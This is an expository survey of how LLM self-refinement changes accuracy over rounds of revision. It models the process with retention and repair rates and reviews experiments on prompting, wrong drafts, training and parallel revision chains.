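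A mistake in a mathematical solution can be a single wrong step in an otherwise convincing argument. ChatGPT's feedback was that 94% of the solutions looked good, although about 25% of its answers were wrong. Even if every solution it criticised was wrong, it approved at least three quarters of the wrong ones. With so few rewrites, accuracy could hardly rise or fall.

The scores by round, averaged over the three models, show how quickly the gains came:

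| Task | Draft | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Making code faster | 22.0 | 27.0 | 27.9 | 28.8 |
| Reversing sentiment | 33.9 | 34.9 | 36.1 | 36.8 |
| Using the given words | 29.0 | 40.3 | 46.7 | 49.7 |

For code, the first round brought about three quarters of the total gain. In the word-inclusion task, it brought a little over half, and each round added roughly half as much as the one before, with gains of 11.3, 6.4 and 3.0 points. Sentiment reversal improved by about a point each round. Its draft score in the round-by-round results is far above the 8.0 average in the main results, so the two tables probably use different measures.

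### The recurrence

A simple model of right and wrong answers produces this kind of shrinking gain. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, describe each round with two numbers. The retention rate, *k*, is the chance that a right answer is still right after one revision. The repair rate, *r*, is the chance that a wrong answer becomes right. If accuracy was *A* with subscript *t* − 1 after the previous round, the right answers after the next one are those that the model kept plus those that it repaired:

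$$A_t = A_{t-1}\,k + (1 - A_{t-1})\,r$$

Accuracy stops changing when the model spoils as many answers as it repairs. Calling that level *L* and putting it on both sides gives *L* = *Lk* + (1 − *L*)*r*, and therefore

$$L = \frac{r}{1 - k + r}$$

Subtracting *L* from both sides of the recurrence shows that each round multiplies the distance to the limit by *k* − *r*. After *t* rounds,

$$A_t = L + (k - r)^t\,(A_0 - L)$$

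As long as the two rates stay the same, accuracy ends up at the same limit for any starting accuracy, *A*₀. *A*₀ affects only the initial distance from that limit.

Suppose the retention rate is 0.95 and the repair rate is 0.20. The limit on accuracy is then 0.20/(0.05 + 0.20), or 80%. At that level, each round changes 5% of the 80% that are right to wrong and corrects 20% of the 20% that are wrong. Both changes equal four percentage points, so accuracy stays the same. The table shows a model that starts below the limit and one that starts above it. The last column shows what would happen if the first model never changed a right answer to a wrong one.

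| Round | Start at 60% | Start at 90% | Start at 60%, retention 1 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 60.0% | 90.0% | 60.0% |
| 1 | 65.0% | 87.5% | 68.0% |
| 2 | 68.8% | 85.6% | 74.4% |
| 3 | 71.6% | 84.2% | 79.5% |
| 5 | 75.3% | 82.4% | 86.9% |
| 10 | 78.9% | 80.6% | 95.7% |

Here *k* − *r* is 0.75, so each round closes a quarter of the remaining distance to the limit, and eight rounds close 90% of the initial distance. The smaller the difference between the two rates, the faster accuracy settles. If they were equal, a revised answer would be just as likely to be right whether the previous one was right or wrong, and accuracy would reach its limit in one round.

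If the retention rate is 1, accuracy approaches 100% for any repair rate *r* above zero. Each round multiplies the share of wrong answers by 1 − *r*, as in repeated sampling with a perfect checker. In practice, this requires an external check that recognises right answers and stops the model from changing them.

### Why a strong model can lose where a weak one gains

In the example, both models change 5% of their right answers to wrong ones and correct 20% of their wrong answers in one round. This raises accuracy by 5 points for the model that starts at 60%, but lowers it by 2.5 points for the model that starts at 90%. Out of 1,000 questions, the weaker model starts with 600 right answers and 400 wrong ones, so it spoils 30 and corrects 80. The stronger model starts with 900 right and 100 wrong, so it spoils 45 and corrects 20.

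A round therefore helps only if

$$r > \frac{A_0}{1 - A_0}\,(1 - k)$$

Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, points out that this requirement rises steeply with accuracy. The repair rate has to be more than 3 times the spoiling rate at 75% accuracy, and more than 19 times at 95%. A model that is right 95% of the time and spoils 5% of its right answers would have to repair 95% of its wrong ones to break even. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) adds that this matters most for reasoning models, since they already answer most questions correctly.

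In *Confidence v.s. Critique*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) measured these rates for 11 models. They had each model answer questions and then revise its answers, mostly by asking it the same question again. The table gives some of their GSM8K results, and the last column gives the limit that the formula implies.

| Model | First answer | After one revision | Retention | Repair | Limit |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
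| DeepSeek-7B | 61.2% | 60.9% | 95.9% | 5.6% | 58% |
| GLM4-9B | 64.9% | 63.7% | 87.9% | 19.0% | 61% |
| Llama3-8B | 71.0% | 78.1% | 91.7% | 44.9% | 84% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 81.3% | 84.0% | 95.6% | 33.8% | 88% |
| Llama3-70B | 90.7% | 92.7% | 97.3% | 48.1% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 91.9% | 92.4% | 99.4% | 14.5% | 96% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 93.6% | 92.1% | 96.8% | 23.9% | 88% |

GPT-4 Turbo lost 1.5 points because it started above its accuracy limit, even though that limit is higher than Llama3-8B's. Llama3-8B gained 7.1 points, but it would do worse than GPT-4 Turbo at revising a strong model's work. If it had started at 93.6% with the same rates, one revision would have lowered its accuracy to 88.7%. GPT-4 Turbo, with its own rates, would have risen to 75.7% from a start of 71.0%.

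Starting accuracy alone doesn't determine whether self-refinement helps. Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-7B both started above 90% and still improved, because they rarely changed right answers to wrong ones or often corrected wrong ones. DeepSeek-7B started at 61%, but it corrected so few wrong answers that its limit was below that.

The same model can also gain on one task and lose on another. In *Beyond Output Critique*, Wan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran one round of Self-Refine with newer models. In the Game of 24, which involves combining four numbers to make 24, GPT-4o kept only 35% of its right answers and corrected 33% of its wrong ones, and its accuracy rose from 17.3% to 33.7%. In sorting words alphabetically, it kept 83% and corrected 55%, but its accuracy fell from 86.3% to 78.8%. Both rates were much higher in word sorting, but GPT-4o started with so few wrong answers that it corrected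 fewer answers than it spoiled.

The word-sorting loss is weak evidence on its own. Across 80 questions, the model changed 12 right answers to wrong ones and 6 wrong answers to right ones, a difference that chance could easily produce. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 had a larger loss in the Game of 24, where it fell from 84.7% to 52.0% after changing 37 right answers to wrong ones and 5 wrong answers to right ones. Averaged over five tasks, one round of Self-Refine raised accuracy from 34% to 36% for GPT-4o, but lowered it from 30% to 25% for GPT-4o mini, from 73% to 70% for o3-mini and from 69% to 61% for DeepSeek-R1.

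Results by difficulty within a single test fit the same explanation. In *MatSciBench* (2025), a set of materials-science questions, five models without extended thinking worsened 342 answers by revising and improved 233. The easy questions had the most right answers to spoil, and accuracy fell by 2.6% on them, compared with 1.8% on medium questions and 1.1% on hard ones.

### What it takes to measure the two rates

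Accuracy before and after revision gives the net change in right answers, but not how many answers were repaired or spoiled. Reitich illustrates this with a result from Huang and colleagues (2024), in which GPT-4 went from 191 right answers out of 200 to 183 after one round. The model may have spoiled 8 answers and repaired none, or spoiled 17 and repaired all 9 of its original mistakes. To find out, a developer has to record which answers changed.

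Measuring the repair rate of a strong model requires a larger test, because the rate depends only on the questions the model gets wrong. On 200 questions, a model with 95% accuracy makes about ten mistakes, so correcting one more of them raises its measured repair rate by about 10 percentage points.

Scoring can distort the rates too. *The Calibration Floor* (2026) examines small and mid-sized models whose first answers are sometimes in a format the scoring program can't read. Such an answer counts as wrong even if its content is right. If the revision gives the same result in a readable format, the program counts it as a repair, although the model corrected no reasoning. Formatting explained nearly all of the swing between gains and losses in that study, and the change in accuracy among readable answers was small. Comparing only questions where both answers are readable avoids the problem.

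### The test on eight models

The formula is useful mainly because one round of revision is enough to forecast accuracy in all later rounds. Yang and colleagues tested such forecasts in their 2025 paper with three commercial models, including GPT-4 Turbo, and five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They used eight datasets covering arithmetic, programming, following instructions, general knowledge and common sense. For each question, they sampled five responses and averaged the results. They estimated the starting accuracy and the two rates from a single revision, calculated the accuracy expected in each round, and compared it with the measured accuracy over five rounds.

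The curves matched closely, and accuracy approached the predicted limit without crossing it. Yang and colleagues judged the match from plots. They ran only some of the 64 possible model-dataset pairs because running all of them would have cost too much. The pairs they report include all eight models on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, and all eight datasets with GLM4-9B.

In a more demanding check, they replaced Llama3-8B's first answers with a chosen mix of right and wrong ones, so that its starting accuracy was 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100%. Accuracy converged on the same value each time. The formula also held when accuracy fell. When they prompted Llama3-8B with "Are you sure?" on GSM8K, its accuracy dropped towards a limit below its starting point. A different prompt gives different rates and so a different limit. The next section covers what affects them.

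This is good evidence that the formula describes simple loops, but the setup made a good fit more likely. Each revision call contained only the latest answer and the same instructions, so the model could not tell round five from round one. Five rounds are also too few to confirm the limit for a model that changes its answers slowly. At Qwen2.5-7B's GSM8K rates, 44% of the initial gap between accuracy and its limit would remain after five rounds.

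The rates Yang and colleagues measured imply that revision without outside feedback can raise some models' accuracy. Llama3-70B's limit on GSM8K, for example, is about 95%, four points above its first answers. For most of the models, though, the possible gain is only a few points, and for some it is negative. Yang and colleagues concluded a year later that the limit all but rules out this kind of revision as a way to raise accuracy, which is too strong given those rates.

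### Unequal questions

The formula uses one retention rate and one repair rate for a whole test, but some mistakes are much easier to repair than others. The easy ones disappear first, leaving harder ones, so the average repair rate falls.

This can make a forecast badly wrong even if the rates for each question never change. Suppose half the questions are easy for the model, and it starts at 90% accuracy on them, with a retention rate of 0.98 and a repair rate of 0.90. On the other half it starts at 30%, with a retention rate of 0.86 and a repair rate of 0.10. Over the whole test, it starts at 60%, with a retention rate of 0.95 and a repair rate of 0.20, the same as in the example above.

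| Round | Forecast from one round | Actual accuracy |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 60.0% | 60.0% |
| 1 | 65.0% | 65.0% |
| 2 | 68.8% | 66.4% |
| 3 | 71.6% | 67.2% |
| 5 | 75.3% | 68.3% |
| Limit | 80.0% | 69.7% |

The first round repairs nearly all the mistakes on the easy half. In the second round, the repair rate over the whole test is only 13%, and the forecast is already more than two points too high. The forecast gain from further rounds is another 15 points, but the actual gain is fewer than 5.

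Differences between questions probably help explain why real loops often level off so soon. In *Self-Correcting Large Language Models* (2025), accuracy generally stopped improving after one or two rounds, on both open-ended and multiple-choice tasks. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) tested up to five passes and found that those after the first revision added almost no information. The recurrence can produce such a sudden stop only if the two rates are close together, but in most of the GSM8K results above they are far apart.

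In programming, the chance of repairing a failed draft can vary so much between tasks that a single average repair rate is a poor guide to any one of them. *Rapid Fixes, Gradual Failures* tested GPT-4, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 over ten attempts at repairing their own programs, starting from several first drafts per task. A failed draft was 36 times more likely to recover if another draft for the same task had already passed the tests than if all of them had failed. The first repair attempt brought 53% of the total improvement in the share of tests passed.

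Reitich measured the forecasting error on arithmetic problems of five levels of complexity. One model solved each problem again after reading another model's solution, which is a different kind of revision but has the same two rates. Forecasts based on average rates were within 0.8 points of the actual accuracy when the new problems had the same mix of levels as the old ones. When all the new problems came from one level, the average error was 7.1 points, and using separate rates for each level reduced it to 3.8. A developer can likewise measure the rates separately for each type of question, provided there are enough right and wrong answers of each type.

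*Deep Self-Evolving Reasoning* (2025) gives each problem its own pair of rates instead of using averages. Its method runs many long loops in parallel.

### Memory and changing rates

The recurrence also assumes that the chance of correcting a wrong answer doesn't depend on what happened in earlier rounds. Yang and colleagues' loop fits this assumption fairly well because each call contains only the latest answer. They checked the two rates over several rounds for Llama3-8B and found them nearly constant. In the original Self-Refine loop, each rewrite prompt also contains all the earlier outputs and feedback, which might make the model either less or more likely to repeat a mistake. Rates measured in one kind of loop therefore don't necessarily apply to the other.

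The programming experiment compared repair with and without the full history. Giving the models the history did not significantly change how often failed programs recovered overall, and it lowered the recovery rate by 7.5 points on the hardest set of tasks. Among programs that never recovered, about 38% stayed identical across all ten attempts without the history, and about 49% did with it. The repair rate for these unchanged programs was effectively zero.

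*Looping Is Not Reliability* (2026) reports a larger departure from the formula. It forced models to revise code three times, even when the code was already correct. With up-to-date traces of the program as feedback, 82.0% of the programs were correct after the first revision, 67.3% after the second and 69.3% after the third. The share that had been correct at some point rose only from 82.0% to 84.7% and then 85.3%.

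From these figures, we can calculate that in the second revision about 79% of the correct programs stayed correct and about 15% of the faulty ones became correct. If those rates had continued, accuracy after the third revision would have been about 58%, 11 points below the actual result. Either the rates changed between rounds, or programs that had once been correct were easier to repair than those that never had been. The pattern also depended on the feedback. When the models received only an up-to-date pass or fail result, the share of correct programs barely changed, at 70.0%, 70.0% and 72.0%.

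After the three revisions with traces, 16% of the programs were broken even though an earlier version had been correct. If the loop had used a reliable test and stopped at the first correct version, 85.3% of the programs would have been correct at the end instead of 69.3%.

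## What makes revision repair answers or damage them

A model's retention and repair rates depend on the task, the wording of the request, the model's training and the information it has about its first answer. Information from outside the model can raise both rates, and some researchers have supplied it in experiments without making this clear.

### Revising with the answer key

Several early reports of successful self-correction used the known answers to decide when to stop revising. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) compared revision with and without those answers. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answered a question, reviewed the answer and answered again, for up to two rounds. In one version, the loop stopped as soon as the answer was right. In the other, called intrinsic self-correction, the model had no outside information and decided for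 itself whether to keep its answer.

| Model and test | One answer | Revision, stopping at the known answer | Revision without it |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |

When the answer key determines which answers get revised, the retention rate is 1, so accuracy can't fall. On a multiple-choice test, even random guessing would raise it. CommonSenseQA has five options per question, so after a wrong answer, two different random guesses among the remaining four would find the right one half the time. That would bring GPT-3.5 to 87.9%, close to the 89.7% it reached by revising.

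Without the answer key, two rounds of revision lowered every model's accuracy on every test in the study. GPT-3.5's loss on GSM8K was small, but GPT-4 fell from 191 right answers out of 200 to 178, which is probably not due to chance. On CommonSenseQA, a single round halved GPT-3.5's accuracy, to 38.1%. Huang and colleagues suggest that the wrong options on that test often seem relevant to the question, so asking the model to review its answer pushes it towards another option.

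Outside information can also enter through the prompt. In the word-inclusion task from the Self-Refine experiments, the feedback prompt described the task more fully than the first prompt did, and refinement raised ChatGPT's score from 44% to 67%. When Huang and colleagues put the fuller description into the first prompt, one call scored 81.8%, and refinement lowered the score to 75.1%.

### Tests and tools

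Few users have an answer key, but many have a test suite or a program that can check part of the work. Such a check can protect right answers by stopping the revision once an answer passes, and it can show the model where a wrong answer fails, but it may do only one of these well. In the experiment where models had to keep revising their code, detailed traces of the program didn't stop them from breaking correct versions.

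In *Instruct-of-Reflection*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found the same weakness in arithmetic. They had GPT-3.5 revise its answers to word problems over several rounds, with and without CRITIC, a method that lets the model run code and read the result. With CRITIC, the model changed fewer right answers to wrong ones, but accuracy still varied from round to round and sometimes fell. The original CRITIC results looked better because they included revisions only of answers known to be wrong. Running a program checks the arithmetic, but a program based on a misreading of the problem also runs without errors.

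### The same models on different tasks

The broadest comparison of models and tasks is *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, which tested 29 open models on BoolQ, GSM8K and Corr2Cause. In Corr2Cause, models judge whether a causal claim follows from a set of correlations. Each model revised its answers once, without outside information. Revision lowered accuracy for 20 of the 28 models tested on BoolQ, 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on Corr2Cause.

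The effect of revision depended on the task, even for closely related models. All five models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (trained on its written reasoning) gained 1.6 to 6.5 points of accuracy on GSM8K but lost up to 3 points on BoolQ. One likely reason is that a model rechecking a calculation can find a definite mistake, but when it reconsiders a yes-or-no question about a passage, it often just finds an argument for the other answer.

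Revision raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on GSM8K from 17.4% to 43.0%, one of the largest gains. It corrected 381 of the model's 1,089 wrong answers (35%) and spoiled 44 of its 230 right ones (19.1%). At those rates, a model that started at 80% accuracy would lose about 8 percentage points.

The low starting score is also suspicious. Eighteen of the 28 models began below 50% on GSM8K, including Qwen2.5-7B at 21.7%. In Yang and colleagues' test, the same model scored 91.9% on its first answers. Some of the prompts asked directly for a final answer, and at least one model had a limit of 256 tokens, so the first answers may have contained too little reasoning. If so, part of Llama's gain came from a second chance to work through the problem. That explanation doesn't fit every model, since Qwen2.5-7B's score fell slightly after revision, to 20.9%.

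On Corr2Cause, Qwen3-Coder-30B's accuracy rose from 56.1% to 83.7% after revision, while Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's fell from 81.7% to 40.4%. Two other models scored exactly 84.77% both before and after revising, which suggests that they answered nearly every question the same way, "yes" or "no". A large change in accuracy on this test may therefore mean only that a model has switched to favouring one of those answers.

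The study reports other limits. Only two of its GSM8K results could be checked against complete records, and in one of those, half of the first responses ran out of tokens before finishing the reasoning. The study included no commercial frontier models.

### How to ask for a revision

A request to reconsider can sound like a hint that the answer is wrong. Krishna, Agarwal and Lakkaraju tested this in *Understanding the Effects of Iterative Prompting on Truthfulness* (2024), using GPT-3.5 and 817 multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions. After the model was asked "Are you sure?" once, its accuracy fell from about 70% to 45%, and it stayed near that level over ten rounds. Every revised response began with an apology, even when the first answer had been right.

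When Krishna and colleagues repeated the question instead, fewer than half of the responses began with an apology, and accuracy rose from 69.1% to 74.2% over the ten rounds. When they asked the model to list relevant facts before answering again, the apologies disappeared and accuracy rose from 68.7% to 73.7%.

The wording of the prompt also explains much of the damage in Huang and colleagues' experiments. One of their prompts asked the model to find problems with its answer. In *Large Language Models Have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability*, Liu, Nassereldine and colleagues (2024) compared that prompt with a neutral one at a temperature of 0. Across six tests, the original prompt lowered average accuracy from 89.1% to 80.5% for GPT-4 Turbo and from 73.8% to 62.1% for Llama 3.1 8B. The neutral prompt raised it to 89.7% for GPT-4 Turbo and 74.8% for Llama.

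Revision can lower accuracy even when the prompt is neutral. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* tested 11 models on BoolQ, using five instructions for revising the same first answers: one neutral, two encouraging the model to keep its answer, and two encouraging it to switch. Average accuracy fell with all five, though least with the neutral one. The more strongly the instructions encouraged switching, the more right answers the models changed to wrong ones, and the extra repairs didn't make up for these losses.

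An overly cautious revision prompt can prevent repairs as well as damage. One GSM8K prompt instructed models to keep the previous answer unless they could name a specific contradiction. OLMo-3-7B then kept essentially all of its answers, spoiling none of the 533 correct ones and repairing none of the 786 wrong ones.

### Choosing which answers to revise

A system can revise only the answers that seem likely to benefit, instead of making the prompt more cautious. The same study trained small classifiers, called gates, to pick these answers from features of the first answer, such as its format and the model's confidence in it. On BoolQ, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy was 80.8% without revision, 72.3% when it revised every answer, and 86.0% when it revised only those the gate selected.

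Gates helped less in other tests. For Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, the gate added only 0.6 points to the gain from revising every answer. For Qwen3-Coder-30B on Corr2Cause, it left accuracy at 56.1%, missing the 27.6-point gain. Model uncertainty doesn't show that revision will help, because revision can't repair every wrong answer.

For each model and test, the study also chose whichever policy appeared best among always revising, never revising and using the gate. In 10 of 82 cases, the chosen policy was less accurate than the first answers. The gate results are provisional because the surviving records don't show that the test questions were always separate from those used to tune the gates.

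### Wrong drafts in the context

Most revision prompts include the draft, and a wrong draft can mislead a model even when the model is looking for mistakes. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues measured this effect in *Contextual Drag* (2026), using 11 reasoning models and eight tests. They kept only questions that three strong open models had answered correctly only some of the time, and used the wrong responses as drafts. Each model answered the questions with no draft, one wrong draft or two wrong drafts in the prompt. When given drafts, it had to check each one step by step and judge whether it was right before writing a new solution. The table gives average accuracy over 16 responses per question.

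| Model and test | No draft | One wrong draft | Two wrong drafts |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5, AIME 2025 | 87.5% | 81.7% | 82.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, AIME 2025 | 66.8% | 55.3% | 40.4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, AIME 2025 | 51.9% | 18.8% | 20.7% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, GPQA Diamond | 47.0% | 16.9% | 13.2% |
| Qwen3-32B, GPQA Diamond | 57.6% | 34.2% | 23.3% |
| Qwen3-32B, Game of 24 | 78.5% | 43.4% | 25.5% |

A model's accuracy when it is given one wrong draft is in effect its repair rate, although some drafts came from other models. On AIME, GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy was 18.8% with a wrong draft and 51.9% when it attempted the same questions from scratch. If the draft is known to be wrong, this model does much better by starting again.

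The evidence is strongest for the open models. With one wrong draft, GPT-5's accuracy changed by between −6.3 and +1.2 points on four mathematics contests, each of which contributed only 10 to 21 questions. The experiment also shows only the harm from wrong drafts. A strong model's drafts are usually right, and right drafts generally improved accuracy.

Cheng and colleagues tested how the two effects balance by running GPT-OSS-20B in an ordinary refinement loop, where the model revised its own previous answer, whether right or wrong. Accuracy gradually declined over the rounds, while majority voting among independent samples became more accurate as samples were added.

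In the Game of 24, models that saw a wrong draft reused parts of its structure even when they didn't copy its answer. Each solution is an arithmetic expression, which can be drawn as a tree with the four numbers at its tips and the operations where branches meet. The number of edits needed to turn one tree into another measures how similar two solutions are. By this measure, new solutions were closer to the wrong draft when the model had seen it than when it hadn't.

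On most tests, models that were told the draft was wrong still scored well below their accuracy without a draft. In the AIME 2024 responses where GPT-OSS-20B correctly judged the draft to be wrong, its final answer was still right only 28.5% of the time, compared with 51.9% without a draft. NVIDIA's OpenReasoning-Nemotron models recovered much better after spotting the mistake, and sometimes exceeded their accuracy without a draft.

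Cleaning up the draft first helped more. In one method, the model planned a solution without seeing the draft, then kept only the draft steps that seemed correct and useful. On GPQA Diamond, this raised GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy from 16.9% to 43.7%, still slightly below the 47.0% it achieved with no draft. The extra calls at least doubled the cost, so for this model a fresh attempt was cheaper and more accurate.

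### Blind spots and training

Where an error appears in the conversation also affects whether a model corrects it. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, inserted the same error either into the user's message or into the beginning of the model's own response, and let the model continue. Some errors were as simple as giving 3 as the sum of 1 and 1. If a model reaches the right answer with probability *u* when the error is the user's and *m* when it is its own, the blind spot is

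$$1 - \frac{m}{u}$$

A model that recovers from 80% of the user's errors and 28% of its own would have a blind spot of 65%, because its recovery rate is 65% lower for its own errors. The average blind spot for 14 open models without reasoning training was 64.5%.

The inserted errors behind that figure were often ones the model would never have made, so it doesn't show that models could fix two thirds of their real mistakes if they saw them as someone else's. When Tsui presented models' own uncorrected errors as the user's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. The rest may have been beyond the models' ability. Tsui also tested correction within one response, whereas a refinement loop often puts the draft into a new user message, as Cheng and colleagues did. This may avoid the blind spot, but it doesn't prevent a wrong draft from misleading the model.

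Training data probably explains much of the blind spot. In five common datasets for training models to follow instructions, the typical example contained no words such as "wait" or "however" that often introduce a correction. In two datasets written by reasoning models, the typical example contained 30 such words in one and 170 in the other. Adding "Wait" after the inserted error, without further training, reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. DeepSeek-V3's accuracy rose from 56.7% to 90.2%, close to the 90.8% of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1.

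A small amount of training had a similar effect. Tsui fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples of reasoning that included corrections, and its blind spot shrank by 76%. Almost none of the examples were mathematical, yet the model became better at correcting mathematical errors, which suggests that it had learned a habit of rechecking rather than new mathematics. Reasoning models had little or no blind spot. This fits the explanation, because their training rewards a right answer even when the model corrects mistakes on the way to it.

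Developers have also trained revision directly with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many responses and becomes more likely to produce those that earn a reward. SCoRe and S²R use it to teach models to check and correct their own answers. *Self-Review Reinforcement Learning (SRRL) with Cross-Episode Memory and Policy Distillation* (2026) describes a version in which the model reviews each failed attempt and then tries again. The training rewards useful reviews and also teaches the model to give the improved answer on the first attempt. On GSM8K, Qwen3-4B and OLMo-3-7B earned higher rewards after this training than after ordinary reinforcement learning.

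This training uses information about which first attempts failed, so the result shows that reviewing mistakes can help a model learn, but not that the trained model can identify which of its answers need revising. If the training also improves first attempts, users may have less reason to ask for a second.

Training a model to abandon bad drafts can also make it worse at using good ones. Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B on 80,000 examples, half with correct drafts to reuse and half with wrong drafts to discard before starting over. When given one wrong draft, the model's accuracy rose from 17.5% to 40.6% on ten AIME 2024 questions, but only from 18.8% to 20.7% on 13 AIME 2025 questions. When given a correct draft, it was less accurate than before the training. In terms of the recurrence, the training raised the repair rate and lowered the retention rate.

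### What happens over many rounds

Accuracy can level off while individual answers keep changing. In the earlier example with a limit of 80%, about 40% of the answers that are right when accuracy levels off would be wrong at least once over the next ten rounds, so the answer a user gets depends partly on when the loop stops.

Models differ in how much they change their answers during revision. *Instruct-of-Reflection* tracked GSM8K answers through repeated revision with CRITIC. GPT-4 was stable on 94.3% of questions, meaning it stayed right or kept giving the same wrong answer. Llama-2-7B was unstable on 89%, moving between right and wrong answers or from one wrong answer to another. More rounds therefore did little for GPT-4 and risked replacing Llama's correct answers with wrong ones.

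Longer loops can also drift from the task. *Another Turn, Better Output?* (Javaji, Gauri and Zhu, 2025) ran four models for 12 turns on 50 problems each in programming, mathematics and generating scientific ideas. After the first turn, each model received only its latest output and a general or specific instruction to improve it.

In programming, the stronger models did best on the first turn, and their success rates often fell to nearly zero by the fourth. Given vague requests for improvement, Claude Sonnet 4 eventually expanded its code to more than 40 times its original length. Leaving out the question probably caused much of this failure. Without a description of the inputs and outputs the tests require, a model can easily break working code while making it more elaborate. Loops that repeat the question in every call, such as Self-Refine, should have this problem less often.

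When the task was generating ideas, repeated revision led to repetition. By the last turn, less than 8.4% of the short phrases in Llama-3.1-8B's responses were new, even when it was told to make the idea more novel. With that instruction, its final response was also over 16 times as long as its first.

The trend was the opposite in mathematics, where most of the new right answers appeared after the seventh turn. Claude Sonnet 4's average accuracy across the different instructions rose from 32.4% to 45.2%, and Llama-3.1-8B's rose from 6.9% to 40.5%. Asking for more detail on each step worked best, raising accuracy to 76% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 82% for Llama-3.1-8B. Asking for an alternative method usually left accuracy below 20%.

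Those gains need confirmation. The problems were difficult olympiad questions, on which an 8-billion-parameter model would not normally beat Claude. The grader was another language model, which received the known answer and all 12 responses together, so it may have given too much credit to long explanations. Javaji and colleagues used automatic tests for the code, so the decline in programming is more reliable than the rise in mathematics.

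### The case for intrinsic self-correction

Later results show that the title of Huang and colleagues' paper is too sweeping. With the neutral prompt, Liu and colleagues found average gains of 0.6 to 1.1 points for all four of their main models. These gains are small, but other prompts had caused large losses in the same kind of setup.

The larger gains from revision are less convincing. On GSM8K, Qwen2.5-14B rose from 74.5% to 88.6% after revision, but its first answers were less accurate than those of the 7-billion-parameter version (83.6%) and the 3-billion-parameter version (85.2%). A larger model in the same family would not normally be so much worse at arithmetic, so unreadable answer formats may have lowered its first score.

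Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) make the strongest case in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* They expected revision to work best where a model can check an answer more easily than it can find one. Their clearest example is SAT, the problem of assigning true or false to each variable so that a logical formula is true. Finding such an assignment can take a long search, but checking one only requires substituting the values. They also used BBEH, a collection of hard reasoning tasks, and multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam. Each cell in the table gives accuracy before and after one revision.

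| Model | SAT | BBEH, open-ended | Humanity's Last Exam |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Mistral Large | 34.6% / 65.0% | 17.0% / 25.7% | 9.5% / 12.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6% / 93.6% | 28.8% / 31.9% | 11.0% / 13.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6% / 92.7% | 35.3% / 47.0% | 13.5% / 20.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.7% / 82.9% | 38.2% / 43.4% | 16.5% / 23.5% |
| Gemini Pro | 97.0% / 100% | 80.9% / 82.3% | 34.2% / 35.4% |

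All five gains on SAT are statistically significant. By the published counts, each model kept between 94% and 100% of its right answers, and the four models other than Gemini Pro repaired between 50% and 74% of their wrong ones. Huang and colleagues had asked why a model that can correct an answer doesn't give the right one straight away. For SAT, the reason is that recognising a solution is much easier than finding it.

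On Humanity's Last Exam, the models had no such advantage. Claude Haiku 4.5 kept only 23% of its right answers and repaired 12% of its wrong ones, so its revised answer depended little on whether the first had been right. That looks more like answering again than finding and fixing a mistake. Revision also lowered Haiku's average score from 0.99 to 0.89 in Codenames, a game where one player gives a one-word clue to several target words. Haiku changed its first clue in about 99% of turns.

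Results on the BBEH tasks support the explanation based on checking. Two language models rated how easy it was to verify an answer to each type of task, and the gains from revision were larger on the types they rated easier (a rank correlation of 0.65). Gains were also larger on tasks that needed more reasoning (0.54). Because the second call adds reasoning as well as a check, these correlations don't show how much of the gain came from finding mistakes.

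Stav and colleagues compared revision only with a single answer, not with fresh samples or a vote. For SAT, a short program can check any proposed solution without error, so a user could sample until one passes instead of having the model judge its own work. Self-correction would be more valuable on tasks with clear requirements that no program can easily check. The open-ended BBEH tasks are closer to this kind, and gains on them ranged from 1.4 points for Gemini Pro to 11.7 for DeepSeek V3.1.

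## Methods that combine sampling with revision

Voting over independent samples fails when the model gives some wrong answer more often than the right one. A chain of revisions can still reach the right answer, but a later revision may replace it with a wrong one. Hybrid methods revise several attempts in parallel, so one bad revision doesn't decide the result, and they can select an answer that was rare among the first drafts. These methods can take hundreds or thousands of calls per question, and few experiments compare them with plain sampling that uses the same amount of compute.

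### Parallel revision chains

*Deep Self-Evolving Reasoning* starts with 64 independent answers to a question and revises each one separately for up to 80 rounds. In each round, the model checks the latest answer and writes a short report, then uses the report to write a revised answer, even if the check passed. The method returns the most common answer across the 64 chains of revisions.

The argument for this design applies the recurrence for self-refinement to a single question. If the model is more likely to correct a wrong answer to that question than to spoil a right one, the probability that a chain is right approaches a limit above one half as revisions continue. A vote among enough chains will then almost always return the right answer.

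Voting over revised answers can work even when the model rarely repairs a wrong answer or spoils a right one. Suppose the model never solves a question on the first attempt, but each round of revision repairs 2% of wrong answers and spoils 1% of right ones. The share of revision chains with the right answer is 18% after 10 rounds, passes one half at round 46 and reaches 61% after 80. A vote of 64 chains is then right about 96% of the time, even if all the wrong chains agree with each other, whereas a vote among first answers would never be right. If the wrong answers differ, the right one can win with much less than half the votes, so voting can work even if the model spoils right answers at a somewhat higher rate than it repairs wrong ones.

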